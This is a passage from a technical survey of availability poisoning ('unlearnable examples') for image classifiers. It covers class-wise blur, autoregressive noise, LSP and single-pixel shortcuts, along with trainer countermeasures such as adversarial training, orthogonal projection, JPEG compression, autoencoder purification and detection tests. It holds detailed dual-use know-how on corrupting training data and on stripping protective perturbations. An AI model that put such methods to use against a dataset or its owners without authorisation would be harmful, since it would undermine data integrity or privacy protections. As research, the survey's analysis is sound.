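Sadasivan and colleagues also analysed the method on artificial data. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of $\mu^\top x$ as the label and is right with probability $\Phi(\|\mu\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

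The owner then applies the filter $[a_y,1,a_y]$ to each class, with $a_y$ between 0 and 0.5. Written as a matrix $A_y$, the filter moves the mean of the class to $yA_y\mu$ and changes its covariance to $A_y^2$. The best boundary for the blurred data is

$$x^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_{1}^{-2}\big)x+2\mu^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-1}+A_{1}^{-1}\big)x+c=0,$$

where $c$ depends only on the filters. The first term is quadratic and vanishes if both classes have the same filter. With different filters, a classifier can use it to tell the classes apart by how neighbouring values vary together, which is no help on clean data.

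The theorem gives an upper bound on this classifier's accuracy on clean data. It also states that, for any filter on one class, the owner can find a filter for the other that makes the classifier worse than the best clean one. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the clean classifier is already optimal on clean data and any different boundary must do worse. The bound is more informative, but the version that Sadasivan and colleagues guarantee to be below 100% never falls below 50%, which is chance for two classes. The theory therefore explains how class-wise blurring can mislead a classifier, but not why ResNet-18's accuracy falls to 18.48%.

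### How visible the changes are, and what networks learn from them

In 2024, Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the perturbations by subtracting each clean CIFAR-10 image from its released version. They also trained a ResNet-18 on each poison and tested it on unseen images, adding the perturbation of each image's own class in one test and that of the next class in the other.

| Poison | Average L2 length | Average largest change to one value | Accuracy with own class's perturbation | Accuracy with next class's perturbation |
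|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 1.07 | 0.68 | 86.33% | 0.86% |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100% | 0% |
| CUDA | 6.63 | 0.54 | 93.17% | 6.38% |

CUDA's average length of 6.63 means a typical change of about 30 steps on the 0–255 scale, nearly four times the usual cap. Part of this change is probably in brightness rather than blur, because dividing an image by its largest value also changes its uniform areas. Even so, Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe the blur as visible. Sadasivan and colleagues chose the blur parameter as a compromise, since a value of 0.5 worked better but blurred the images more. They argue that a trainer cannot be sure a given image is poisoned, because real photographs are often blurry too, but they concede that someone might notice if the whole dataset were blurred.

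The two accuracy columns confirm that the networks mostly classify by the perturbation and ignore the object in the image. The result for autoregressive noise is the most informative because the noise on the test images was new, so the network could not have memorised it and must have learned the autoregressive rules.

CUDA's secret filters are less secure than autoregressive noise if an original image leaks. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, and a single CIFAR-10 image paired with its blurred copy gives about a thousand equations per colour channel to solve for them. A trainer could then try to undo the blur on the rest of the class. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that publishers delete their originals. In 2024, however, Kim and Sandoval-Segura raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78.53% without any leaked originals, by sharpening the blurred images and removing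 their finest detail.

### A poison without linear separability

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' separability test on more poisons. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, correctly classified at least 99.9% of the perturbations for every poison except autoregressive noise. Its accuracy on autoregressive noise was only 39.58%, lower than its 53.88% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive noise scored only 13.77% on clean test images.

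The way the owner generates the noise explains why a linear classifier must fail. If every starting value changes sign, so does every later value, because the rule only multiplies and adds. Positive and negative starts are equally likely, so a perturbation $\delta$ and its negative $-\delta$ are equally likely in the same class. A linear classifier gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot\delta+b_k$. To rank class A above class B for both $\delta$ and $-\delta$, it needs

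$$(w_A-w_B)\cdot\delta+(b_A-b_B)>0\quad\text{and}\quad-(w_A-w_B)\cdot\delta+(b_A-b_B)>0 .$$

Adding the two conditions gives $b_A>b_B$. The same argument for the noise of class B gives $b_B>b_A$, so no linear classifier can classify every example of both classes correctly. The 39.58% accuracy is still above the 10% expected from guessing, probably in part because it was measured on the training examples, and a classifier with 30,720 weights can partly memorise 50,000 examples.

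A second 2023 test used the released images instead of the perturbations. Logistic regression fitted 53.97% of the images with autoregressive noise and 53.94% of the clean ones, so the noise gave a linear classifier almost no help. The hand-set convolutional classifier separates the noise perfectly. It has two layers with weights and, for one colour channel, only 200 parameters, with 90 in the filters and 110 in the final layer.

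The draft of Yu and colleagues' paper claimed that linear separability is necessary, but one working counterexample is enough to refute that. CUDA may be a second counterexample. Sadasivan and colleagues say that its perturbations are not linearly separable, but they base this on t-SNE plots. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warned, when discussing a different poison, that linearly separable data can look mixed in such a plot. Fitting a linear classifier to CUDA's perturbations would settle the question.

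### What "simple to learn" would have to mean

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested in 2023 that "simple perturbations" might describe effective poisons better than linearly separable ones. This fits the shortcut explanation, but it needs a definition of "simple", and the results for autoregressive noise rule out the obvious one, linear separability.

How simple a perturbation is depends on the kind of network. A linear classifier easily separates random class patterns but cannot fully separate autoregressive noise. In the 2022 tests on ResNet-18 at an L2 length of 0.5, however, autoregressive noise still worked as a poison and random patterns did not. Autoregressive noise follows a rule that holds in every 3 × 3 window, which suits a network built from small filters better than a random pattern that it has to piece together from across the image.

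The strength of the noise also matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues correctly argued in 2022 that the matching filter gives zero however the noise is scaled. But the other filters' responses shrink with the noise, and at some point the image content must drown out the difference between those responses and zero. The perturbation therefore has to be easy to find within a photograph, not only by itself.

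The claim that networks learn simple perturbations also risks being circular, because it cannot be wrong if "simple" just means "whatever networks end up learning". The 2022 finding that faster-learned poisons are more effective does not fully avoid this problem, because speed was measured in the same training runs as the accuracy it was meant to explain. A better test would choose a measure of simplicity in advance, such as the size of the smallest convolutional network that can separate the perturbations, and then check whether it predicts how well new poisons work.

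A workable definition of "simple" would require only that the type of network the trainer uses can fit the labels more easily from the perturbation than from the image, after the usual crops and flips. It cannot require that the network learn the perturbation before anything else, because accuracy on clean images peaks early in training under both autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise.

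## How trainers remove or detect the patterns

Most countermeasures remove one kind of signal, so a countermeasure that defeats random class patterns may do nothing against optimised noise. Adversarial training restores most of the lost accuracy under nearly every poison that changes each colour value by at most a small amount, but it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

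### Adversarial training

Before each weight update, the trainer searches for the small change to each image that raises the network's loss the most, and then trains on the changed image. Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this limits the harm an availability poison can do. Let $D$ be the clean data and $\hat D$ the perturbed data, and suppose that no perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$. Then for any classifier $f$,

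$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x'+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the average loss on clean images, and the right side is what adversarial training minimises. The inequality holds because every clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of its released copy, so the trainer's search includes the change that exactly undoes the poison. The worst change in that search gives at least as high a loss. The bound doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will make the right side small, and it fails if the trainer's budget is smaller than the data owner's.

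In 2021 tests at 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 84.57% accuracy on clean images after adversarial training on random class patterns. The same training on clean data gave 85.18%, so the poison lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.62%, so most of the gap comes from adversarial training itself. With the five optimised attacks in the comparison, accuracy after adversarial training was between 82.84% and 86.74%.

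The trainer often needs less than the full budget. In 2021, Tao and colleagues limited the poisons to an L2 length of 0.5 and found that a training budget of about 0.1 removed most of the effect of random patterns. The best budget was about 0.25 for optimised noise computed for each image and 0.4 for optimised class patterns. Random patterns of length 0.5 are probably close to the point where they stop working, so weakening them slightly may be enough.

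Liu and colleagues varied the trainer's budget in 2026, using seven search steps per update. The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.31% | 86.41% | 80.59% | 60.15% |
| LSP | 69.65% | 84.70% | 79.79% | 59.65% |
| Autoregressive noise | 71.07% | 73.11% | 71.72% | 64.29% |
| Error-minimising noise | 87.04% | 85.91% | 80.21% | 62.53% |
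| NTGA | 79.46% | 82.52% | 77.53% | 57.68% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) | 80.56% | 83.93% | 77.77% | 60.01% |
| SEP | 80.63% | 74.34% | 72.17% | 63.22% |
| REM | 29.01% | 42.84% | 82.67% | 62.88% |

Under adversarial training with a radius of 2/255, the two surrogate-free poisons remained more effective than every optimised attack except REM, which Fu and colleagues designed to survive such training. REM lost its advantage at 8/255. At 16/255, adversarial training itself lowered accuracy more than any of the poisons did, since even clean data gave only 60.15% accuracy.

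### Why it works, and why single pixels escape

Tao and colleagues also analysed an artificial two-class problem in 2021. For label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature has an average of $y$ and many weak features each have an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. The data owner can shift each feature by $\epsilon=2\eta$. One attack reverses the weak features' average to $-\eta y$, and the other triples it to $3\eta y$.

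If all features are equally noisy, the best ordinary linear classifier weights each feature by its average $m_j$. The best linear classifier against worst-case shifts of up to $\epsilon$ uses

$$w_j\;\propto\;\mathrm{sign}(m_j)\,\max(|m_j|-\epsilon,\,0).$$

Adversarial training subtracts the budget from every feature and ignores any feature with nothing left. With $\eta$ = 0.01, the strong and weak features have weights of 1 and 0.01 on clean data. The first attack changes the weak weight to −0.01, and adversarial training sets it to zero. The second attack changes it to 0.03, and adversarial training returns it to 0.01. The same procedure therefore counters two opposite attacks, much as it works on both error-minimising and adversarial noise.

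A random class pattern adds a difference of at most $\epsilon$ to colour values that are otherwise only weakly related to the class, so the adversary in adversarial training can cancel the pattern by subtracting it. One-Pixel Shortcut changes its pixel by 0.68 on average, more than 20 times the usual training budget of 8/255, so subtracting the budget barely affects it. In 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 11.77% accuracy after adversarial training on this poison, no better than after ordinary training. Their adversary was limited in how much it could change each colour value. Tao and colleagues' bound holds for any measure of distance, so an adversary with an L2 budget of √3, the most that one pixel can change, would cover the poison in principle. But that budget would also let the adversary damage the rest of the image.

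A data owner could also make a random pattern stronger. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that if a pattern with values of ±ε makes a dataset linearly separable, raising the values to ±(ε + η) keeps the dataset separable against an adversary with budget η, because the adversary can take at most η off each value. Patterns at 8/255 make CIFAR-10 almost perfectly separable, so patterns at 16/255 should keep it that way under adversarial training at 8/255, but they would be twice the usual limit for imperceptible changes.

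They also prove that a poison with four times the trainer's budget can always keep the data separable if images have enough colour values. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, this condition holds only when the trainer's budget is at least about 48/255, far above the budgets in use. The 2023 experiments nevertheless showed a sharp threshold. With error-minimising noise at 8/255 and no augmentation, accuracy was 10.13% when the trainer's budget was 2/255, 18.64% at 3/255 and 69.92% at 4/255.

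### Projecting the pattern out

If a linear classifier can find the pattern, the trainer can delete it before training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published this method, orthogonal projection, in 2023:

1. Train a linear classifier on the released images. On CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
2. Apply a QR decomposition, $W=QR$. The ten columns of $Q$ cover the same directions as those of $W$, but they all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
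3. Replace every image $x$ with $x-QQ^\top x$, which removes whatever the image contains in those ten directions.
4. Train the real network on the result.

In a small example, an image has four values, (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5), and its class pattern is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Adding them gives the released copy, (0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, is $q$ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Multiplying the released copy by $q$ value by value and summing the products gives 0.4, and subtracting $0.4q$ from the copy leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6). The same steps on the original image give the same result, so they remove the whole pattern, along with the part of the photograph that lay in the same direction.

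The extra work is 20 epochs of training a linear model and one pass over the data. The table compares orthogonal projection with adversarial training at 8/255 in the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10. Its second column gives the share of released images a linear classifier could fit.

| Training data | Linear fit | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.94% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
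| Class-wise random noise | 100% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Regions-4 | 100% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| LSP | 100% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 100% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Autoregressive noise | 53.97% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 100% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 100% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| NTGA | 31.48% | 84.85% | 82.21% |
| REM | 77.21% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
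| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 62.40% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| One pixel plus error-minimising noise (CIFAR-10-S) | 100% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Projection beat adversarial training on every poison with one fixed pattern per class, and on LSP. It hardly helped against adversarial poisoning, even though a linear classifier perfectly separates those perturbations when given them without the images. The trainer has only the released images, and a linear classifier trained on those learned weights that looked like the weights from clean data, so projection removed image content and left the noise in place. Projection also worked on NTGA even though a linear classifier fitted its images poorly, and this exception is unexplained.

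Projection would fail against autoregressive noise even if the trainer knew the rules that generate it. The 124 values in the first two rows and columns of each 32 × 32 channel determine the rest of that channel's noise, so the noise of one class can fill up to 372 directions across three channels. Removing the noise of ten classes could require projecting out 3,720 directions, but an image has only 3,072.

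A simpler idea, subtracting the average image of each class, fails. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it in 2023 and got 13.05% on LSP and 12.62% on One-Pixel Shortcut. If $m_y$ is the average clean image of class $y$ and $v_y$ the pattern, the trainer computes

$$(x+v_y)-(m_y+v_y)=x-m_y .$$

The trainer has replaced the pattern with a new one, $-m_y$, which also differs between classes and is missing from the test images. Projection avoids this because it applies the same operation to every image, whatever its class.

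Projection removes one direction per class, which hurts accuracy more when there are many classes and the images are small. In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-100 with class-wise random noise, projection reached 51.23% accuracy and adversarial training reached 58.83%. On clean CIFAR-100, projection lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. A trainer using projection would thus do better with the poisoned set than with the clean one, probably because the classifier's weights pick up the poison when there is one and useful image content otherwise.

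### Greyscale and JPEG

Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed simple image compression as a countermeasure in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023). The trainer converts the images to greyscale, saves them as JPEG files, or reduces the number of colour levels. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and channel shuffling, which randomly reorders the red, green and blue channels. The table includes PIL, their own linear-surrogate attack. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

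| Training data | Greyscale | Channel shuffle | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.84% | 91.99% | 90.99% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
| LSP | 82.79% | 73.04% | 26.17% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Autoregressive noise | 38.38% | 14.25% | 53.53% | 86.53% | 83.35% |
| Error-minimising noise | 89.15% | 57.64% | 25.75% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| REM | 69.35% | 64.37% | 67.21% | 82.85% | 82.79% |
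| NTGA | 70.55% | 56.21% | 41.57% | 63.48% | 74.64% |
| TAP | 19.38% | 13.56% | 20.10% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
| SEP | 9.61% | 9.80% | 12.18% | 83.08% | 82.43% |
| PIL | 17.01% | 10.88% | 35.26% | 50.87% | 76.71% |

Converting images to greyscale removed most of the effect of LSP and error-minimising noise, while JPEG compression removed only part of it. The reverse was true for SEP and TAP. The following explanation, based on colour and spatial frequency, is an inference, but simple calculations fit the LSP figures well.

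In a photograph, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Subtracting one channel from another cancels much of the photograph, so a faint pattern that varies between channels stands out in the colour differences. Greyscale conversion discards those differences and also weakens the pattern by averaging the channels. The usual formula is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the three channels carry independent patterns, their weighted sum is typically 0.67 times as large as each one, so LSP's typical change of 6 steps per value drops to 4. Over 1,024 grey values, the pattern then has an L2 length of about 0.50, the length at which class-wise random noise stopped working on ResNet-18 in 2022.

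The channel-shuffling results support the same conclusion. Shuffling keeps all the colour information but scrambles which channel carries which pattern. It raised accuracy under LSP to 73.04% but did nothing against SEP. The surrogates used to make SEP and TAP had learned to recognise objects from clean photographs, so the resulting noise may consist largely of shapes and textures that remain visible in greyscale.

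JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, from a uniform tone to the finest checkerboard. It then rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of a step size fixed for that wave. The steps are generally larger for fine detail, which people notice less, and lower quality settings enlarge all of them.

LSP also uses patches of 8 × 8 pixels. After JPEG converts the image to one brightness and two colour channels, the perturbation typically changes each channel by about 4. A uniform change of 4 across a block shifts the strength of the uniform wave by 8 × 4 = 32. At quality 50, the rounding steps for that wave are 16 for brightness and 17 for colour, so the change is about two steps and survives. It is about 0.8 of a step at quality 20 and 0.4 at quality 10, so rounding often erases it. Measured accuracy was 34.72% at quality 50, 54.04% at quality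 20 and 79.34% at quality 10.

Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel spreads its strength over all 64 waves. With the same typical pixel change of 4, each wave changes by only about 4. At quality 50, JPEG rounds the brightness waves in steps of 10 to 121, so most of the noise disappears. Autoregressive noise isn't independent between pixels, but rounding breaks the exact relation between neighbouring values that defines it. The 2026 comparison didn't include class-wise random noise, but the calculation suggests that JPEG would remove much of it too.

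Neither form of compression suits every poison, so the trainer has to choose. In 2023 tests by Zhu and colleagues, image shortcut squeezing restored accuracy to between 83.84% and 85.64% under error-minimising noise, adversarial poisoning, REM, NTGA and autoregressive noise. Accuracy reached only 67.11% under the surrogate-free 16-block pattern, which resembles LSP.

### Undoing class-wise blur

CUDA blurs images with filters instead of adding a pattern that a trainer could subtract, and ordinary augmentation leaves its effect mostly intact. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, accuracy under CUDA was 23.74% in greyscale, 25.72% with shuffled channels and no more than 30.70% under any augmentation tested. Greyscale conversion mixes the channels of each pixel but does not change how strongly a filter has blurred the edges.

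Kim and Sandoval-Segura raised accuracy to 78.53% in 2024 by combining sharpening with removal of the finest detail, which acts on the blur itself. Sharpening every image with one filter would not be enough, because it multiplies each frequency by the same factor in every class and preserves the ratios between classes. Removing the finest detail reduces the differences between classes, because the blurs differ most there. Under the one-dimensional filters [0.1, 1, 0.1] and [0.3, 1, 0.3], the finest waves keep 0.67 and 0.25 of their strength relative to uniform areas. Waves of half that frequency keep 0.83 and 0.63, and very slow changes keep nearly all of their strength under both filters. Sharpening makes what remains look more like an unblurred test image.

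### Purification with a learned compressor

JPEG uses the same rounding steps for every dataset. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a compressor, a variational autoencoder, on the poisoned images themselves. It turns each image into a short random code and reconstructs the image from that code. Training balances accurate reconstruction against limiting the information in the code.

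Their explanation of why this removes poisons starts from a feature that has a different average in each of two classes. Let $r$ be half the distance between the averages divided by the spread within a class. Once the feature has been rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, its distance from a standard normal distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, satisfies

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\;\le\;K\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

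The limit on information keeps the code close to a standard normal distribution, so features with a large $K$ are distorted most. $K$ is at most 0.35 at $r$ = 1 and at least 1.61 at $r$ = 10. An effective poison tends to have a large $r$, with classes far apart and little variation within each, so the compressor distorts the property that makes the poison effective. The simplest form of this argument doesn't apply to autoregressive noise, because that noise averages zero in every class.

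Their full system, D-VAE, has a second decoder that predicts the perturbation from the code and a trainable vector for each class. The trainer fits the system to the poisoned data, subtracts the predicted perturbations, and fits it again to the resulting images. After a second subtraction, the trainer uses the reconstructions as the new training images. Yu, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this gave 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the best earlier methods, and 75% on a 100-class ImageNet subset, compared with 64%. The ImageNet result is about 4 points below training on clean data.

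The amount of compression needs tuning. In 2024 tests on LSP, REM and error-minimising noise, Yu, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the code became more restricted, then fell once the compressor started to discard useful image content. At equal image quality, the autoencoder gave higher accuracy than JPEG. It also needs no clean images. Two purification methods based on diffusion models do need them, and the researchers consider those methods impractical for that reason.

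### Detecting a poisoned dataset

The trainer has to suspect a problem before using any of these methods, and accuracy on held-out released images does not reveal one. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues proposed two tests that need only the released data.

The first test fits a very simple network to the images. Such a network fits clean photographs poorly, so high accuracy on the training data suggests a poison. The threshold is 70%. In 2023 a linear classifier fitted 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 100.0% of those with class-wise random noise and 82.48% of those with adversarial noise. A network with one hidden layer fitted 57.33%, 99.13% and 97.52%. The hidden layer is needed to detect adversarial noise on CIFAR-100, where the linear classifier fitted only 37.41% of the perturbed images and the larger network fitted 83.34%. Another layer would make the test unreliable, because the network would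 fit clean images too well.

In the second test, the trainer shifts every colour value up or down by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains a ResNet-18 on the result. The trainer then measures accuracy on held-out released images without the shift. The shift disrupts learning from ordinary photographs but hardly affects learning from a poison. With 0.5 subtracted, accuracy in the 2023 tests was 49.08% on clean CIFAR-10, 100.0% with class-wise random noise and 90.96% with autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier cannot detect.

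Arithmetic suggests why the poisons survive. The positive and negative values in a random pattern nearly cancel, so projecting a uniform shift of 0.5 onto a pattern at 8/255 gives about 0.9, compared with a signal of 3.0 from the pattern itself. The weights of the filter that recognises an autoregressive rule sum to zero, so a uniform shift does not change its output.

Both tests judge a whole dataset and cannot pick out individual poisoned images. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found that the shift test flagged a dataset when 60% of its images carried random patterns (77.53%) but not when 40% did (65.92%). They checked for false alarms on only three clean datasets. At the 70% threshold, neither the two-layer test nor the shift test flagged any of them, but each missed one poisoned dataset. The first test would wrongly flag a clean dataset that is easy to classify, such as the MNIST collection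 of handwritten digits, because linear classifiers label well over 70% of its images correctly.

Strong augmentation hides the poison from these tests and also makes it less harmful. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues used random crops with resizing, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale. With this augmentation, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean images and 27.28% of those with sample-wise error-minimising noise. The same augmentation raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images with that noise from 10.09% to 75.62%.

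They improved on this by adding noise that is hard for an adversarially trained two-layer network to classify. In 2023 the combination reached 93.51% accuracy on the 16-block pattern, close to clean training, and 80.20% on autoregressive noise. On adversarial poisoning it reached only 61.19%, compared with 84.75% for adversarial training. Here too, the surrogate-free patterns were easier to remove than the noise from a well-trained surrogate.

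### What the poisoned network has learned

A trainer who has some clean images can skip the repair and reuse the poisoned network by retraining only its last layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 5,000 clean images. The table compares the poisons in their tests, and each figure is for the best epoch.

| Poison used to train the features | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
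|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 47.70% |
| LSP | 43.31% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 69.99% |
| NTGA | 57.12% |
| REM | 41.02% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% |

With class-wise random noise and autoregressive noise, the network learned useful features in the first few epochs, then lost them as it came to rely on the synthetic pattern. With adversarial poisoning and NTGA, the features kept improving until training ended, even though the network classified clean images poorly.

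The result for random noise depends on the network and the data. In the same 2023 experiments, VGG-16 reached 72.08% accuracy. Features from ResNet-18 gave 27.35% on SVHN, worse than the 32.05% from an untrained network, but 47.41% on CIFAR-100, where an untrained network gave 8.13%.

The practical gain for a trainer is doubtful. In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, and it reached 68.78% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but a trainer with that many clean images could apparently do as well by ignoring the images that contain random noise.

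### What this means for privacy

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue from these results that low test accuracy does not prove privacy. Keeping information about an owner's photographs out of a model is a different goal from making the model classify badly. Class-wise random noise makes the model classify badly but, on CIFAR-10, does not keep the information out. LSP comes closer to doing both, but only if the trainer leaves the images unchanged.

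Nobody can revise images after publication, so a poison has to withstand every method that trainers later invent, while a trainer can store the data and wait for a method that works. One-Pixel Shortcut appeared in 2022 with strong results against adversarial training, and orthogonal projection removed it a year later.

Combining poisons makes removal harder. In the 2023 comparison, models trained on CIFAR-10-S, a combined poison, reached only 12.22% test accuracy with adversarial training and 39.43% with projection. CIFAR-10-S needs a surrogate, but an owner could instead try combining surrogate-free poisons, such as a single pixel to resist adversarial training and autoregressive noise to resist projection. The trainer could respond by projecting out the pixel and then compressing the images with JPEG.

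Liu and colleagues take a more favourable view. They accept that a model can always relearn from images that people can still recognise, and they count it as a practical victory if the trainer has to use adversarial training and still loses some accuracy. That argument is weaker for the surrogate-free poisons, because the trainer has options that need less computation. Adversarial training with three search steps takes about four times as many passes as ordinary training. With roughly the same computation, a trainer could prepare four versions of the data, by projection, greyscale, JPEG and sharpening, train a model on each, and keep the one that does best on a few hundred clean photographs.

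## Transfer to new data, other training methods and text

In most of the tests so far, the data owner perturbed a fixed set of images, and the trainer used the labels to train a classifier from random starting weights. But an owner may keep taking photographs, and a trainer may learn without labels, start from a pretrained network, or use the images for a different task.

### New images

An owner who has drawn a random pattern for a class can add it to every later photograph of that class. For each new photograph, the owner draws new random numbers around the same vertex with LSP, draws a new random start with autoregressive noise, and applies the same filter again with CUDA. One-Pixel Shortcut uses images to choose its pixels, but the owner could presumably reuse those pixels on later photographs.

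Most optimised attacks need either gradient steps on a surrogate or another run over the whole dataset for each new image. DeepConfuse is an exception because it uses a trained generator.

The owner could try to reuse optimised noise instead of recomputing it. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested this by moving each perturbation to a different image, either in the same class or in another one. The noise of a class must have stayed together when it moved to another class, since a complete shuffle would have broken the link with the labels and made every poison harmless. ResNet-18 reached these accuracies in the 2023 tests (TUE is their own attack):

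| Dataset and poison | Original image | Other image, same class | Image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise | 15.88% | 30.74% | 30.15% or 33.91% |
| CIFAR-10, LSP | 14.07% | 13.59% | 13.15% |
| CIFAR-10, TUE | 10.67% | 10.16% | 10.90% |
| CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise | 6.59% | 21.63% | 35.50% |
| CIFAR-100, LSP | 2.13% | 2.44% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-100, TUE | 0.76% | 1.11% | 1.13% |

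The paper gives two figures for one of the cells. Error-minimising noise lost part of its effect when transferred because it depends on the image it is added to. LSP perturbations do not depend on the image, so moving them to other images is equivalent to drawing new ones, and the small differences in their results are probably due to chance.

Ren and colleagues also added noise made for CIFAR-10 to other datasets. When the new dataset had more images per class, they created extra perturbations by mixing two from the same class. When it had more classes, they mixed perturbations from two different classes:

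$$\delta'=\alpha\,\delta_i+(1-\alpha)\,\delta_j$$

The table gives accuracy in these 2023 tests. TUE has three versions, so its cells show a range.

| Noise made for CIFAR-10 | SVHN, up to 5,000 images per class | Full SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 27.59% | 24.72% | 21.80% |
| LSP | 9.58% | 7.77% | 9.35% |
| TUE | 9.77–11.29% | 11.72–13.95% | 5.10–10.53% |

An owner using LSP would have no reason to mix perturbations, because they can pick more vertices instead. LSP generated directly for CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy to 2.13%, compared with 9.35% for the mixed version. Mixing puts the new classes between the old ones, so the classes are closer together and harder to tell apart.

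### Building separability into an optimised attack

Ren and colleagues took the idea for TUE from LSP. They reasoned that LSP transfers because its separability depends only on the perturbations and the labels. To give an optimised attack the same property, they needed a measure of separability that gradient steps could improve.

Let $\sigma_i$ be the average distance of the perturbations in class $i$ from their centre, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. Their measure, the class-wise separability discriminant, combines this ratio over all pairs of classes:

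$$\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

A low value means that the classes are compact and far apart. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise scored 1.74, LSP scored 0.55, and the three versions of TUE scored between 0.52 and 0.71.

The LSP score can also be used to estimate how much LSP perturbations vary within a class. If the shared patterns of two classes have equal length and are at right angles, the score is √2 times the length of the individual part divided by the length of the shared part. A score of 0.55 then implies that the individual part is about 0.39 times as long as the shared part. The earlier calculation of what a leaked original reveals used an assumed ratio of one third, which is close to this estimate.

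TUE minimises this measure together with a second loss, which targets training without labels. In a 2023 experiment, Ren and colleagues minimised only the separability measure, and ResNet-18 reached 9.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.03% on CIFAR-100. The measure uses neither the images nor a network, so these perturbations were in effect another surrogate-free poison, even though gradient steps produced them. TUE's surrogate therefore seems to add little for ordinary supervised training.

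Transfer became unreliable when the error-minimising objective replaced the separability measure. Accuracy after transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN then ranged from 11.14% to 79.25% across the three versions.

### Training without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to give two randomly altered copies of the same image similar features, and usually to give different images dissimilar features. The trainer then freezes the network and fits a linear classifier to its features, and only fitting the classifier requires labels.

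In supervised training, a network can solve the whole task using a pattern that predicts the label. Such a pattern is much less useful in contrastive learning, because the network has to distinguish between images of the same class. If all 5,000 cat images carry the same pattern, it cannot help the network tell them apart, so the network still has to learn from the photographs themselves.

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, compared surrogate-free and optimised poisons under SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. They measured how evenly each trained network spread the features of clean and poisoned images, and called the difference the uniformity gap. When the gap is large, a classifier fitted to poisoned features is unlikely to work on clean ones. The 2024 results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include these:

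| Poison | Clean test accuracy | Uniformity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | – |
| LSP | 90.6% | 0.00 |
| Autoregressive noise | 88.8% | 0.09 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 86.7% | 0.01 |
| Error-minimising noise | 89.0% | 0.03 |
| REM | 88.6% | 0.04 |
| NTGA | 86.9% | 0.12 |
| DeepConfuse | 86.1% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 48.4% | 0.44 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 41.5% | 0.77 |
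| SEP | 37.3% | 0.25 |
| TUE | 48.1% | 0.76 |

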